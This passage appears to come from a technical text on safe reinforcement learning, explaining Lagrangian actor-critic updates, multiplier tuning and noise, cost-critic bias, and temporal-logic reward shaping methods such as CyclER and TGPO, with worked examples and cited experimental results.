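In the two-route problem, full compliance means always taking the safe route. If the robot has to commit to one route, the only other policy breaks the rule with probability 0.3, so $\epsilon$ can be anything up to 0.3. The risky route gains 4 in reward, so any $\lambda$ above $4/0.3=13.33$ is large enough. The general formula gives a much more conservative threshold of 333 when step rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$.

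If the robot can randomise, the assumed gap disappears, because taking the risky route rarely enough brings the violation probability as close to zero as desired. Taking it once in a million runs, for example, gives a probability of 0.0000003. A large enough finite $\lambda$ still prevents all violations. Taking the risky route in a share $p$ of runs changes the score by $(4-0.3\lambda)p$, which is negative for every $\lambda$ above 13.33. The same threshold works for every $p$ because the reward gain shrinks in proportion to the risk. The car that chooses its speed has no gap either, but there every finite $\lambda$ leaves some violations, because a tiny risk brings a gain that is large relative to that risk.

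Shah and colleagues note that the gap always exists for a finite set of policies and sometimes for an infinite one. Their experiments use Gaussian policies, whose parameters vary continuously, so the theorem does not automatically apply. In the world with coloured regions, agents trained with $\lambda=100$ or $200$ made no visits to the accepting state. With $\lambda=300$ they made 2.0 visits per run and earned 37.2 in task reward, and with $\lambda=400$ they made 2.1 visits and earned 34.3. These results are consistent with a threshold above which the exact value of $\lambda$ matters little, but they cover only one task and four values.

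Very large multipliers amplify the critic's errors during training. At $\lambda=333$, an error of 0.01 in the critic's estimate of the violation probability changes the score by 3.33, almost as much as the difference in reward between the two routes.

The theorem also does not help a user who is willing to accept some violations. With a limit of 0.1, any $\lambda$ above 13.33 still selects the safe route and a reward of 6, not 7.33. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by penalising only the excess over the limit:

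$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\{0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\}.$$

At $\lambda=20$, the safe route scores 6, the risky route scores $10-20\times0.2=6$, and the one-in-three mixture scores 7.33, because it reaches the limit without exceeding it. The mixture is the only best policy for every $\lambda$ above 13.33. Assuming a zero duality gap, Moeini and colleagues proved more generally that any multiplier at least as large as the largest optimal one is compatible with the best policy, and that any policy their updates converge to is optimal and within the limit.

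However, this penalty depends on the average over all runs, so it is no longer a sum of step rewards that an ordinary algorithm can maximise. Applying it run by run would not help the two-route robot. Every violating run exceeds the limit by 0.9, so the average penalty is $0.27\lambda p$, which is again proportional to the share of risky runs. The robot would therefore still prefer one of the pure routes at almost every $\lambda$. To learn the mixture of routes, the robot needs an accurate estimate of its average cost, and near the limit a small error in that estimate switches the whole penalty on or off.

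## The actor, critic and multiplier updates, step by step

Lagrangian actor-critic methods update the critics, the actor and the multiplier $\lambda$ a little at a time in a single loop, because finding the best policy for each value of $\lambda$ before trying the next would take far too long. In both the off-policy and on-policy versions, the state $s$ includes the memory that the rule requires, such as an automaton state or flags.

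### The off-policy loop

In Ikemoto and Ushio's method, the cost $c$ is the STL reward with its sign reversed. After every step, the agent adds a record $(s,a,r,c,s')$ to a replay buffer that holds up to 100,000 records, and draws 64 of them at random. Random sampling matters because consecutive steps of a run are similar, and a network trained on them in order would keep adapting to the most recent steps.

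The reward critic $Q_R$ and the cost critic $Q_C$ then move towards target values:

$$y_R=r+\gamma\,Q_R^-\big(s',\pi^-(s')\big),\qquad y_C=c+\gamma\,Q_C^-\big(s',\pi^-(s')\big).$$

Suppose a step has cost $c=0$, $\gamma=0.99$, and the predicted cost from the next state is 0.2. The target is $0 + 0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.198$, so a current estimate of 0.15 should rise. If the run terminates at this step, for example in a crash, the target should be $c$ alone.

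The minus signs mark target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the actor and critics. After each update, every copy moves 1% of the way towards its original, so closing 63% of a fixed gap takes about 100 updates. Without these copies, each change to a critic would also shift the critic's own target, and the estimates could oscillate.

The actor's parameters change so as to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_R(s,\pi(s))-\lambda\,Q_C(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

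averaged over the states in the batch. Suppose that driving slightly faster raises $Q_R$ at a rate of 2 and $Q_C$ at a rate of 0.4. With $\lambda=4$ the net rate is $2-1.6=0.4$, and the actor learns to speed up. With $\lambda=6$ it is $-0.4$, and the actor learns to slow down.

Finally, the multiplier changes according to the cost critic's estimate at starting states $s_0$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[Q_C(s_0,\pi(s_0))]-d\big)\big\}.$$

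The cost to come from the start of a run is the cost of the whole run, so this average estimates $J_C$ without any test runs. The full loop is short:

```
start with actor π, critics Q_R and Q_C, slow copies, λ = 1, empty buffer
at every environment step:
    take action a in state s; observe r, c and s'
    add (s, a, r, c, s') to the buffer; draw a random batch
    move Q_R(s, a) towards r + γ · slow Q_R at s'
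    move Q_C(s, a) towards c + γ · slow Q_C at s'
    change π to raise Q_R(s, π(s)) − λ · Q_C(s, π(s))
    λ ← max(0, λ + η · (mean Q_C at starting states − d))
    move each slow copy 1% of the way to its original
```

TD3 uses the lower of its twin critics' estimates for rewards, but the cautious choice for costs is the higher one. A cost critic that uses the reward rule would therefore underestimate violations.

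SAC adds an entropy bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, to the actor's objective and the reward critic's target. The cost critic's target omits the bonus, because otherwise the multiplier update would compare $d$ with a mixture of violations and entropy. SAC also adjusts $\alpha$ during training, raising it when the policy's entropy is below a set level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that $\alpha$ is constructed in the same way as the safety multiplier, with entropy in place of cost, so SAC-Lagrangian in effect has two multipliers.

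### The on-policy loop

PPO-Lagrangian starts each round by running the current policy, for 20,000 steps in Spoor and colleagues' experiments. Its critics estimate state values, $V_R$ and $V_C$. The one-step advantage estimate has the same form for costs as for rewards,

$$\delta_t=c_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t),$$

and generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method, adds up these estimates over the steps that follow:

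$$\hat A_{C,t}=\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma g)^k\,\delta_{t+k}.$$

The setting $g$, often 0.95, determines how far to trust the critic. With $g=0$ the estimate relies on the critic after one step, and with $g=1$ it uses the actual costs up to the end of the run. (Most papers call this setting $\lambda$ too, but it has nothing to do with the multiplier.)

This calculation credits progress through a temporal rule. Suppose a car nears a stop sign and the critic predicts a violation with probability 0.3. If the car stops at the line, the automaton records the stop and the prediction drops to 0. The step has zero cost and a cost advantage of $-0.3$, so the agent learns immediately that stopping was useful.

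The mixed advantage combines the two estimates:

$$\hat A=\hat A_R-\lambda\,\hat A_C.$$

In PPO-LTL, Zhang and colleagues subtract one such term for each rule, with its own multiplier. PPO then uses the mixed advantage in its ordinary clipped objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big\{\omega_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\omega_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big\}\Big],$$

where $\omega_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. The multiplier update has the same form as before, but uses the average cost $\hat J_C$ of the episodes just collected.

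```
repeat:
    run π for one batch of episodes; record rewards and costs
    Ĵ_C ← average cost per episode
    λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Ĵ_C − d))
    compute A_R and A_C for every step with the critics
    A ← (A_R − λ · A_C) / (1 + λ)
    for several passes over the batch:
        change π to raise the clipped objective with A
        move V_R and V_C towards the observed returns and costs
    discard the batch
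```

OmniSafe's code follows this order and updates the multiplier first. Zhang and colleagues update it after the policy, so the new $\lambda$ takes effect only in the next batch.

Another variant, used in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), clips the reward and cost terms separately. Suppose an action has higher reward and higher cost than average, and it has already become 30% more likely. With a clipping limit of 20%, the reward term no longer affects the update, but the cost term still pushes the probability down. If reward and cost were instead combined into a single advantage that was positive, clipping would switch off both terms.

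### One batch with numbers

Suppose the policy rolls through the stop sign in 30% of runs and stops in the rest. Its average violation cost is 0.3, above the limit of 0.1. Rolling through saves time and earns 5 more reward than stopping. Relative to the policy's average, rolling through has a reward advantage of 3.5 and a cost advantage of 0.7, while stopping has a reward advantage of $-1.5$ and a cost advantage of $-0.3$.

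With $\lambda=4$ and a step size of $\eta=10$, the multiplier rises to

$$4+10\times(0.3-0.1)=6.$$

| $\lambda$ | Action | $\hat A_R-\lambda\hat A_C$ | Divided by $1+\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Roll through | $3.5-2.8=0.7$ | 0.14 |
| 4 | Stop | $-1.5+1.2=-0.3$ | −0.06 |
| 6 | Roll through | $3.5-4.2=-0.7$ | −0.10 |
| 6 | Stop | $-1.5+1.8=0.3$ | 0.04 |

The new multiplier makes stopping more likely, whereas the old one would have favored rolling through. The switch happens at $\lambda=5$, where the penalty for a violation that is sure to happen equals the 5 points of extra reward. Clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of stopping by more than a fifth, from 0.7 to 0.84, so the violation rate falls to about 0.16 after this batch. Because this is still above the limit, the next update raises $\lambda$ to 6.6.

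### Where the multiplier gets its signal

The two loops measure $J_C$ differently. The cost critic's estimate is biased, and the measured episode cost is noisy.

The bias arises because the actor is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, and some predictions are low only by mistake. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.1, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The lower of the two estimates is 0.05 in three cases out of four, so the chosen action appears to cost 0.075 on average. Under a limit of 0.08, the multiplier would fall even though the policy exceeds the limit. The critic's targets include its own predictions for later states, so the error also spreads to its estimates for earlier states.

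In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared the SAC-Lagrangian critic's predictions on two tasks with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often violated the constraint. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as the main reason for violations during training, including in methods without a multiplier.

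Wu and colleagues explain why such errors do more harm in the cost critic than in the reward critic. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, the same action still ranks highest. But the multiplier update compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. If that limit is 0.1 and the true cost is 0.11, an estimate of 0.09 moves $\lambda$ in the wrong direction.

The remedy is to train several cost critics, usually 4 or 6, and use the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If four critics predict 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, the mean is 0.09, and adding half the standard deviation gives 0.101. In a button-pressing task with rare costs, this margin did not produce overestimates early in training, because the critics had not yet learned to predict the costs. Temporal rules with a one-off cost for a violation are likely to have the same problem.

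Wu and colleagues' algorithm also averages the cost critic over states from the buffer, not over starting states. This matches their definition of the constraint, but it does not measure the probability that a run violates a rule. Suppose 18% of runs break a rule, always at the halfway point, and then continue with no further cost. The expected future cost averages 0.18 in the first half of a run and is 0 in the second half. The average over all states is 0.09, so under a limit of 0.1 the multiplier would fall.

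Using measured costs avoids the critic's errors. In an on-policy batch, their average is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost of the policy that collected them, but it is noisy because a batch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the true violation rate is 0.01, equal to the limit, 82% of such batches contain no violations, and the rest show a rate of at least 0.05, five times the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ therefore drifts down most of the time and occasionally jumps up. Larger batches reduce the noise but delay changes in $\lambda$.

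An off-policy method can use measured costs too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trains the actor with a cost critic but updates $\lambda$ from the undiscounted cost of actual episodes, to keep the critic's bias out of the multiplier. With DDPG or TD3, these episodes include exploration noise, which can cause violations that the final policy would avoid. The measured cost is then higher than the final policy's cost, unless the agent also runs test episodes without noise.

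Undiscounted episode costs also count late violations in full, whereas discounting in Ikemoto and Ushio's method leaves them with almost no effect on the multiplier. Late violations affect the actor more, because it also trains on states shortly before a violation, where the predicted cost is high. But if $\lambda$ has fallen to zero, the predicted cost has no effect on the actor's update.

### Separate critics or one combined critic

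Stooke and colleagues train separate reward and cost critics, rather than a simpler single critic on the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, because $\lambda$ may change quickly. Suppose an action has a reward value of 10 and a cost value of 0.3, so its combined value is 8.8 when $\lambda=4$. If $\lambda$ rises to 6, separate critics give the new value, 8.2, immediately, while a combined critic still predicts 8.8 until further training corrects it.

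A combined critic also gives no estimate of $J_C$, so the multiplier update has to use measured costs. If an off-policy agent stored only the combined reward, its old records would also contain outdated penalties. Separate critics require some extra computation, though apparently not much. In Zhang and colleagues' smaller environment, training PPO-LTL, with its monitors and multiplier updates, took only 4% longer than training plain PPO.

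### One multiplier per rule or one for all

A single multiplier has the same weakness as a single budget, because one cost being under its limit can offset another being over. In the earlier driving example, collisions have a weight of 10 and a limit of 0.01, and leaving the lane has a weight of 1 and a limit of 0.5. If the measured rates are 0.04 and 0.1, the weighted total is 0.5, below the joint limit of 0.6. With $\eta=10$, a shared multiplier therefore falls by 1, which reduces the penalty on collisions even though they exceed their limit. With separate multipliers and unweighted costs, the collision multiplier rises by 0.3 and the lane-departure multiplier falls by up to 4.

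Separate multipliers need a separate cost advantage, and normally a separate critic, for each rule. Each multiplier also depends on its own measurements, which are especially noisy for rare events. If the rules conflict and no policy can meet every limit, several multipliers can rise together without settling. One multiplier per rule is still the better default for rules that have their own limits, and a shared multiplier makes sense only if the designer accepts trading one kind of violation for another.

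### Scaling reward against cost

Dividing the mixed advantage by $1+\lambda$ limits the size of policy updates. Without the division, the cost term is multiplied by 99 at $\lambda=99$, and one update could change the policy drastically. With it, the reward and cost weights are 0.01 and 0.99, and they sum to 1 for any $\lambda$. The best policy for a given $\lambda$ stays the same because the division scales every policy's score equally. Stooke and colleagues use the division in all their experiments, including those with the ordinary multiplier update. The documentation for SafePO, a library from the developers of OmniSafe, also includes this step.

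Ikemoto and Ushio's actor update has no such division. They use the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. This offsets a slow rise in $\lambda$ but not a sudden one.

The division does not help with the choice of units. If all rewards are ten times larger, the multiplier at the stop sign has to reach 50 instead of 5, and with the same $\eta$ it takes ten times as many updates to get there. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost gradient by

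$$\beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert},$$

which makes the two gradients equally long at $\lambda=1$. They tested this on a navigation task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without $\beta$, training went very differently in the three cases, and with it the learning curves were nearly identical.

However, $\beta$ changes during training, so a fixed $\lambda$ no longer sets a fixed penalty per unit of cost. With exact gradients, the reward and cost gradients can balance only at $\lambda=1$, unless both are zero. Spoor and colleagues used the same scaling for their fixed multipliers, so these multipliers describe the relative strength of the two gradients, not slopes of the graph of reward against cost.

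Another approach is to normalise the rewards and costs themselves. SafePO's developers found that normalising observations consistently helped, but normalising rewards did not always help. If the program normalises costs, it should still use the raw costs for the multiplier update, because $d$ is in the original units.

### Keeping the multiplier in range

The $\max\{0,\cdot\}$ in the update keeps $\lambda$ from going negative. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$, the measured cost is 0, the limit is 0.1 and $\eta=10$. Without the floor, the next value would be $-0.5$, and the agent would receive a reward of 0.5 for each violation. After a long safe period, $\lambda$ could be far below zero, and violations would have to continue for some time before they were penalized.

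A cap on the multiplier matters when the agent cannot meet the limit or has not yet learned how. Early in Ikemoto and Ushio's two-region task, an agent without pre-training rarely satisfied the formula. Its multiplier grew until the constraint dominated the actor's updates, and the task reward declined. A cap preserves some of the reward's influence, though possibly only a little. Spoor and colleagues cap the multiplier at 100 in one of their two update methods, and at that cap the reward has a weight of about 1% after division by $1+\lambda$. A cap that is too low fails to enforce the constraint. In the stop-sign example, with a cap of 4, rolling through would remain the better choice however often the car broke the rule.

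### How fast the multiplier should move

The multiplier normally changes more slowly than the networks, because otherwise it would be updated using the costs of a policy that has not yet adjusted to the previous value of $\lambda$. In Ikemoto and Ushio's experiments, the multiplier's learning rate is 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate for the actor and critics. As with state augmentation, a slow multiplier allows more violations while the penalty builds up.

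Stooke and colleagues tried updating the multiplier very quickly on a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons. With a rate of 0.1, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes during the first 500 updates. This kept the cost close to the limit, but the agent earned less reward than with a rate of 0.001 because it often had little opportunity to learn from rewards.

The multiplier's learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing the unit of cost and the optimiser. In SafePO's example, the rate is 0.035, the cost limit is 25 and the episode cost is 50, so the plain formula would raise $\lambda$ by $0.035\times25=0.875$. With a violation probability of 0.3 and a limit of 0.1, the same rate would raise $\lambda$ by only 0.007. Raising it from 4 to 5 in the example of the driver at the stop sign would take 143 such updates.

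SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam, as Ikemoto and Ushio do. Because Adam divides out the size of the gradient, a persistent violation raises $\lambda$ by about 0.035 per update, whether the excess is 25 or 0.2. The number of updates therefore limits how far $\lambda$ can rise. OmniSafe's example run has 10 million steps in batches of 20,000, which makes 500 updates, enough to raise $\lambda$ by about 17.5. The two-route robot, which needs $\lambda=13.33$, would take about three quarters of such a run to reach that value from zero. In Ikemoto and Ushio's setup, 600,000 updates of 0.00001 can add only about 6 to the starting value of 1. If the measured cost is still above the limit when training ends, the designer should check whether $\lambda$ was still rising before concluding that the task is impossible.

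## Learning from sampled trajectories

If the multiplier is still rising late in training, the policy may be breaking the rule too often. The rise may also come from a few unlucky episodes, a rule the agent has never satisfied, or cost estimates based on the behaviour of earlier policies.

### Noise in the measured violation rate

Suppose a policy breaks the rule in 10% of its runs, exactly the limit, and each batch contains 20 episodes. The measured violation rate then has a standard error of

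$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{20}}\approx0.067,$$

about two thirds of the rate itself. The multiplier ought to stay where it is, but with a step size of $\eta=10$ it typically moves by 0.67 per batch. It falls in 39% of batches (those with one violation or none), stays the same in 29% and rises in 32%. A batch with four violations, which occurs 9% of the time, raises $\lambda$ by 1. At the stop sign, where the better action changes at $\lambda=5$, such a batch could take $\lambda$ from 4.5 to 5.5. The agent would then start learning to stop, although the policy's true violation rate had been at the limit all along.

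A smaller $\eta$ shrinks these jumps but does not make the measurements more informative. The multiplier adds up the measured excess from every batch, so over $n$ batches a real excess grows in proportion to $n$ and the noise in proportion to $\sqrt n$. If the true rate is 0.12 and the policy stays the same, the accumulated excess takes about 53 batches, or more than a thousand episodes, to reach twice the typical noise. This number does not depend on $\eta$, which scales both the excess and the noise. A small $\eta$ does keep the policy from changing much while the excess accumulates. Collecting more episodes before each update would also reduce the noise, but lowering the standard error to 0.01 takes 900 episodes.

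Episodes without violations also give only limited evidence that a policy is safe. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes still has a 5% chance of completing 100 without a violation, so 100 clean episodes only show that the failure rate is probably below about 3%. To support a limit of 1%, the designer needs about 300. Ikemoto and Ushio measure success on 100 episodes at a time, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of 2%.

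Picking the best policy seen during training makes the problem worse. If 50 saved policies all have a true violation rate of 0.1, at least one will almost certainly complete its batch of 20 episodes without a violation. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

### When no run satisfies the rule

With noise, the agent at least samples both compliant and violating runs. But many temporal rules require several events in the right order, and an untrained agent may never produce that sequence. If it completes each of three stages with probability 0.1, it satisfies the rule in one run out of a thousand, and about 2% of 20-episode batches contain a success.

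Suppose every failed run has a cost of 1, and every run so far has failed. The cost critic learns to predict 1 everywhere, so every cost advantage is zero. Multiplying the advantages by a larger $\lambda$ leaves them at zero, so the agent still learns nothing about the rule. Because the measured cost is 1, with $d=0.1$ and $\eta=10$, $\lambda$ rises by 9 per batch and reaches 90 after ten batches. If the method divides the advantage by $1+\lambda$, the agent then almost stops learning from the reward too. Without the division, small errors in the cost critic, multiplied by 90, can outweigh the reward.

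If $\lambda$ is small or rises slowly, the agent instead learns to maximise the reward and ignores the rule. This can make compliance even rarer, because a policy that does well at the task may avoid the states where the agent could learn to comply.

### Ikemoto and Ushio's robot

Both outcomes appear in Ikemoto and Ushio's experiments. A simulated two-wheeled robot starts somewhere in the lower left quarter of a 4-by-4 working area and moves at most 0.1 per step. Two 1-by-1 target regions lie on the right-hand side, with a gap of 1 between them. The reward penalises leaving the working area and subtracts the squared size of the speed and steering commands, as a measure of fuel, so the best policy without a rule is to stand still.

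The robot has to satisfy one of two STL formulas:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Phi_1&=G_{[0,900]}\big(F_{[0,99]}A\wedge F_{[0,99]}B\big),\\
\Phi_2&=F_{[0,450]}\big(G_{[0,49]}A\vee G_{[0,49]}B\big).
\end{aligned}$$

$\Phi_1$ is the two-region patrol and $\Phi_2$ is the 50-step stay, both discussed earlier. The reward still matters under $\Phi_1$ because some ways of patrolling use more fuel than others. The robot can drive backwards, so it can shuttle across the gap without turning. At a fifth of full speed, a round trip takes 100 steps, which is just fast enough to satisfy $\Phi_1$ if we ignore noise, and the fuel penalty per step is 0.04 instead of the 1 at full speed.

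In their main experiments, Ikemoto and Ushio trained SAC with a Lagrange multiplier for 600,000 steps, or about 600 episodes under $\Phi_1$ and 1,200 under $\Phi_2$. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. They compared ordinary training with a two-phase version. The first phase, pre-training, lasts 300,000 steps. During it, the actor ignores the task reward and learns only from the STL critic and SAC's entropy bonus, and the multiplier stays fixed. The second phase, fine-tuning, adds the task reward and the multiplier updates. Both versions train for the same total number of steps, so the two-phase version does not get more data.

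Under $\Phi_1$ without pre-training, compliance eventually approached the limit, but the growing multiplier lowered the task reward along the way. With pre-training, the agent came close to the limit much sooner and then improved its reward. Under $\Phi_2$ without pre-training, the agent kept a high task reward, above $-20$, but its compliance remained far below the threshold. Pre-training again brought compliance close to the threshold. The results are learning curves without final figures, so they show the direction of these effects more clearly than their size.

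Pre-training probably works because it gives the critic successful runs to learn from before the fuel penalty leads the robot to stand still. The replay buffer holds 100,000 records, so if it discards the oldest first, none of the pre-training data remains after the first third of fine-tuning. From then on, the agent has to keep producing successful runs itself. Ikemoto and Ushio also warn that the sudden change of objective can temporarily destabilise learning, and suggest phasing in the new objective gradually.

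They then changed other parts of the method, all under $\Phi_1$:

| Agent | Compliance |
|---|---|
| SAC, 5 inputs (position, heading and two flags) | Reached the limit |
| SAC, 300 inputs (the raw window of 100 states) | Did not improve |
| TD3 | Met the limit |
| DDPG | Stayed far from the limit |
| SAC without double critics | Near the limit in pre-training, worse in fine-tuning |

The raw window contains everything in the flags, but the network failed to extract it in the time available.

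The last three rows concern double critics, which TD3 and SAC use and DDPG lacks. Removing the second critic from SAC is a cleaner test than comparing TD3 with DDPG, which differ in other ways too. Without the second critic, SAC's performance fell only in fine-tuning, when the multiplier updates began. This fits the earlier point that a uniform error leaves the ranking of actions unchanged but distorts a comparison with a fixed limit. Ikemoto and Ushio record compliance as a reward, so the lower of the two estimates is the cautious one here.

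### Eventual discounting and Cycle Experience Replay

Pre-training helps only if the agent occasionally satisfies the rule when it ignores the reward, which may not happen with longer rules. Shah and colleagues' method, Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), therefore gives the agent credit for partial progress through the automaton.

The method starts from a measure for endless rules, such as visiting the red, yellow and green regions for ever without entering blue. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, introduced this measure, which discounts by the number of visits to an accepting state, not by time:

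$$V_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma_\varphi^{\,j_t}\,r^{\text{LTL}}_t\Big].$$

Here $r^{\text{LTL}}_t$ is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $j_t$ counts the visits so far, including the current one. Suppose a robot completes laps at steps 100, 200 and 300. With $\gamma_\varphi=0.99$, the visits are worth 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Ordinary discounting at the same rate would give 0.37, 0.13 and 0.05. A robot that patrols forever collects 99 in total, regardless of lap length, while one that stops after three laps collects 2.94.

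The total multiplied by $1-\gamma_\varphi$ approximates the satisfaction probability if failing runs stop visiting accepting states early enough. For the CyclER version of this value, Shah and colleagues proved that the error is at most $\epsilon$ if no failing run visits an accepting state after step $M$ and $\gamma_\varphi\ge(1-\epsilon)^{1/(M+1)}$. For $M=10$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, this requires $\gamma_\varphi\ge0.9954$. If a robot can complete many laps before it fails, $\gamma_\varphi$ must be much closer to 1.

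Eventual discounting removes the penalty for slow laps, but the agent still receives nothing until it completes the first one. CyclER fills this gap in three steps:

1. Before training, a program lists every path through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and every cycle from one accepting visit to the next, leaving out those with detours.
2. After each episode, the program checks how far the agent progressed along each path or cycle. If a path has $n$ transitions, each one that the agent made is worth $1/n$.
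3. The program keeps the credits from the path with the highest total and discards the others. It does this separately for each stretch between accepting visits.

Shah and colleagues work through an episode in a two-dimensional world called FlatWorld, in which the agent visits red and later green but has not yet reached yellow. The automaton has three possible paths to its accepting state:

| Path | Credit for red | Credit for green | Total |
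|---|---|---|---|
| Red, yellow and green all at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

CyclER uses the third path, so the agent receives a reward of 1/3 for each visit. Without this shaping, the agent would have received no reward for the episode. The first two paths are impossible because the regions do not overlap, but the program does not require this information in advance.

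The credit for a step can depend on what happens later. If the episode had ended after red, the second path would have had the highest total and the visit to red would have been worth 1/2. This does no harm here, since both paths give a reward for going to red, but it adds some noise to the critic's targets.

A transition earns credit only once between visits to an accepting state. Without this limit, the agent could collect credit forever by repeating a loop that shares a transition with an accepting cycle but never reaches an accepting state. The agent's input includes a list of the transitions already made.

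When distances are available, the method can also reward movement towards the next event. The credit is the change in the event's robustness, divided by the full range of robustness values and the length of the path. If the largest possible distance is 10 and the path has three transitions, reducing the distance to red from 2 to 1.5 earns $0.5/(10\times3)\approx0.017$. Shah and colleagues point out that using the robustness of the whole formula instead would work poorly for endless rules, because it barely differs between a run with one lap and a run with three.

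### Tests of Cycle Experience Replay

The experiments used PPO on three tasks with continuous movement. FlatWorld has the rule about coloured regions and small purple areas that give a reward. In Zones, a simulated robot must keep visiting four coloured zones, and hazard areas reduce its reward. In Buttons, the robot must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and bonus areas give a reward. CyclER used distances only in Zones and Buttons.

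Each cell in the table gives the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the average task reward. The first comparison method, LCER, uses the eventual-discounting reward without credit for partial progress. TLTL rewards robustness over the whole run, and BHNR rewards it over a moving window.

| Method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
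| LCER | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
| LCER, trained on the rule only | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0 / −4.0 | 0.0 / 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 / −0.8 | 0.0 / 35.8 |

Only CyclER followed the rule in all three tasks. LCER earned high rewards in FlatWorld and Buttons by ignoring the rule and settling near clusters of bonus areas. In Zones, following the rule left CyclER with far less reward than any other method. The figures describe the best policies from training, over 50 runs with a longer time limit. They count visits and don't measure the satisfaction probability. An average of two laps shows that the agent can repeat the task, but not how many runs ended in a violation.

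In another FlatWorld test, an agent was trained with CyclER on the rule alone, without the task reward. It made 2.2 visits per run, compared with 2.0 for agents trained on both, but its task reward was 27.4 rather than 45.3. The agents trained on both had learned to patrol slightly more slowly and collect more reward by making detours to purple areas.

Shah and colleagues choose their fixed $\lambda$ by a search, and describe the lack of a more systematic method as a limitation. The full results of the FlatWorld sweep mentioned earlier also show how much task reward the agents earned when they ignored the rule:

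| Fixed $\lambda$ | Accepting visits | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

The main comparison also used $\lambda=400$ in FlatWorld, but its task reward was 45.3, which is 11 points higher than in the sweep. The 3-point difference between $\lambda=300$ and $\lambda=400$ may therefore well be chance, but the jump from no laps to two is too large to be.

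These experiments do not show how the shaped reward would work with a changing multiplier. An adaptive version could train the actor and critic on the shaped reward and update $\lambda$ from the share of runs that fail. It should not use the CyclER credits to measure compliance, because an agent that always visits red and green but never yellow would collect two thirds of the credit for a lap.

CyclER also depends on the rule having intermediate steps. Without a distance measure, it gives the same reward as the unshaped method for the rule "eventually stay in region $x$ forever". The number of cycles can also grow quickly. The automaton for Zones has only 8 states but 44 cycles. Shah and colleagues noticed no significant slowdown at this size, but expect that more complex rules could cause one.

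### Timed subgoals for STL

STL rules add deadlines, which make progress harder to define. To satisfy $F_{[0,160]}A\wedge F_{[0,160]}B$, the robot can visit the regions in either order and at any time up to step 160, so it is unclear which one it should be approaching now. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) solve this by choosing the times first. A schedule might be "reach $A$ at step 35 and $B$ at step 120". The policy receives the schedule, the current time and its progress as inputs. It is rewarded for getting closer to the next subgoal, with bonuses for reaching each subgoal and completing the whole task, and a penalty for entering forbidden areas.

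Some schedules set times that are physically impossible to meet, so the program more often samples schedules for which the critic predicts the policy will do well from the starting position. It mixes these with random schedules and the best ones from earlier training. Relying on the critic alone lowered the success rate in a simple test environment from 80% to 54%, probably because an untrained critic steers the search towards poor schedules.

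Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on 10 rules in each of five simulated environments, with 7 random seeds. In the simplest environment, a point moving in a plane, TGPO succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 84.1% for an agent given a window of past states. Its advantage was much larger with a simulated drone and a four-legged robot, where it succeeded in 86.5% and 61.6% of cases respectively, while most other methods succeeded in less than 10%. The other methods had ten attempts from each starting position and kept the best, while TGPO had one.

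Tests in the simplest environment separate the parts of the reward:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness at the end of the run | 11.7% |
| With a penalty for forbidden areas | 46.9% |
| With the penalty and a bonus per subgoal | 49.8% |
| With the penalty and distance to the subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

Most of the gain comes from feedback at every step on the distance to the current subgoal. The bonus for completing a subgoal helps much less, presumably because the agent has to find the subgoal before receiving the bonus.

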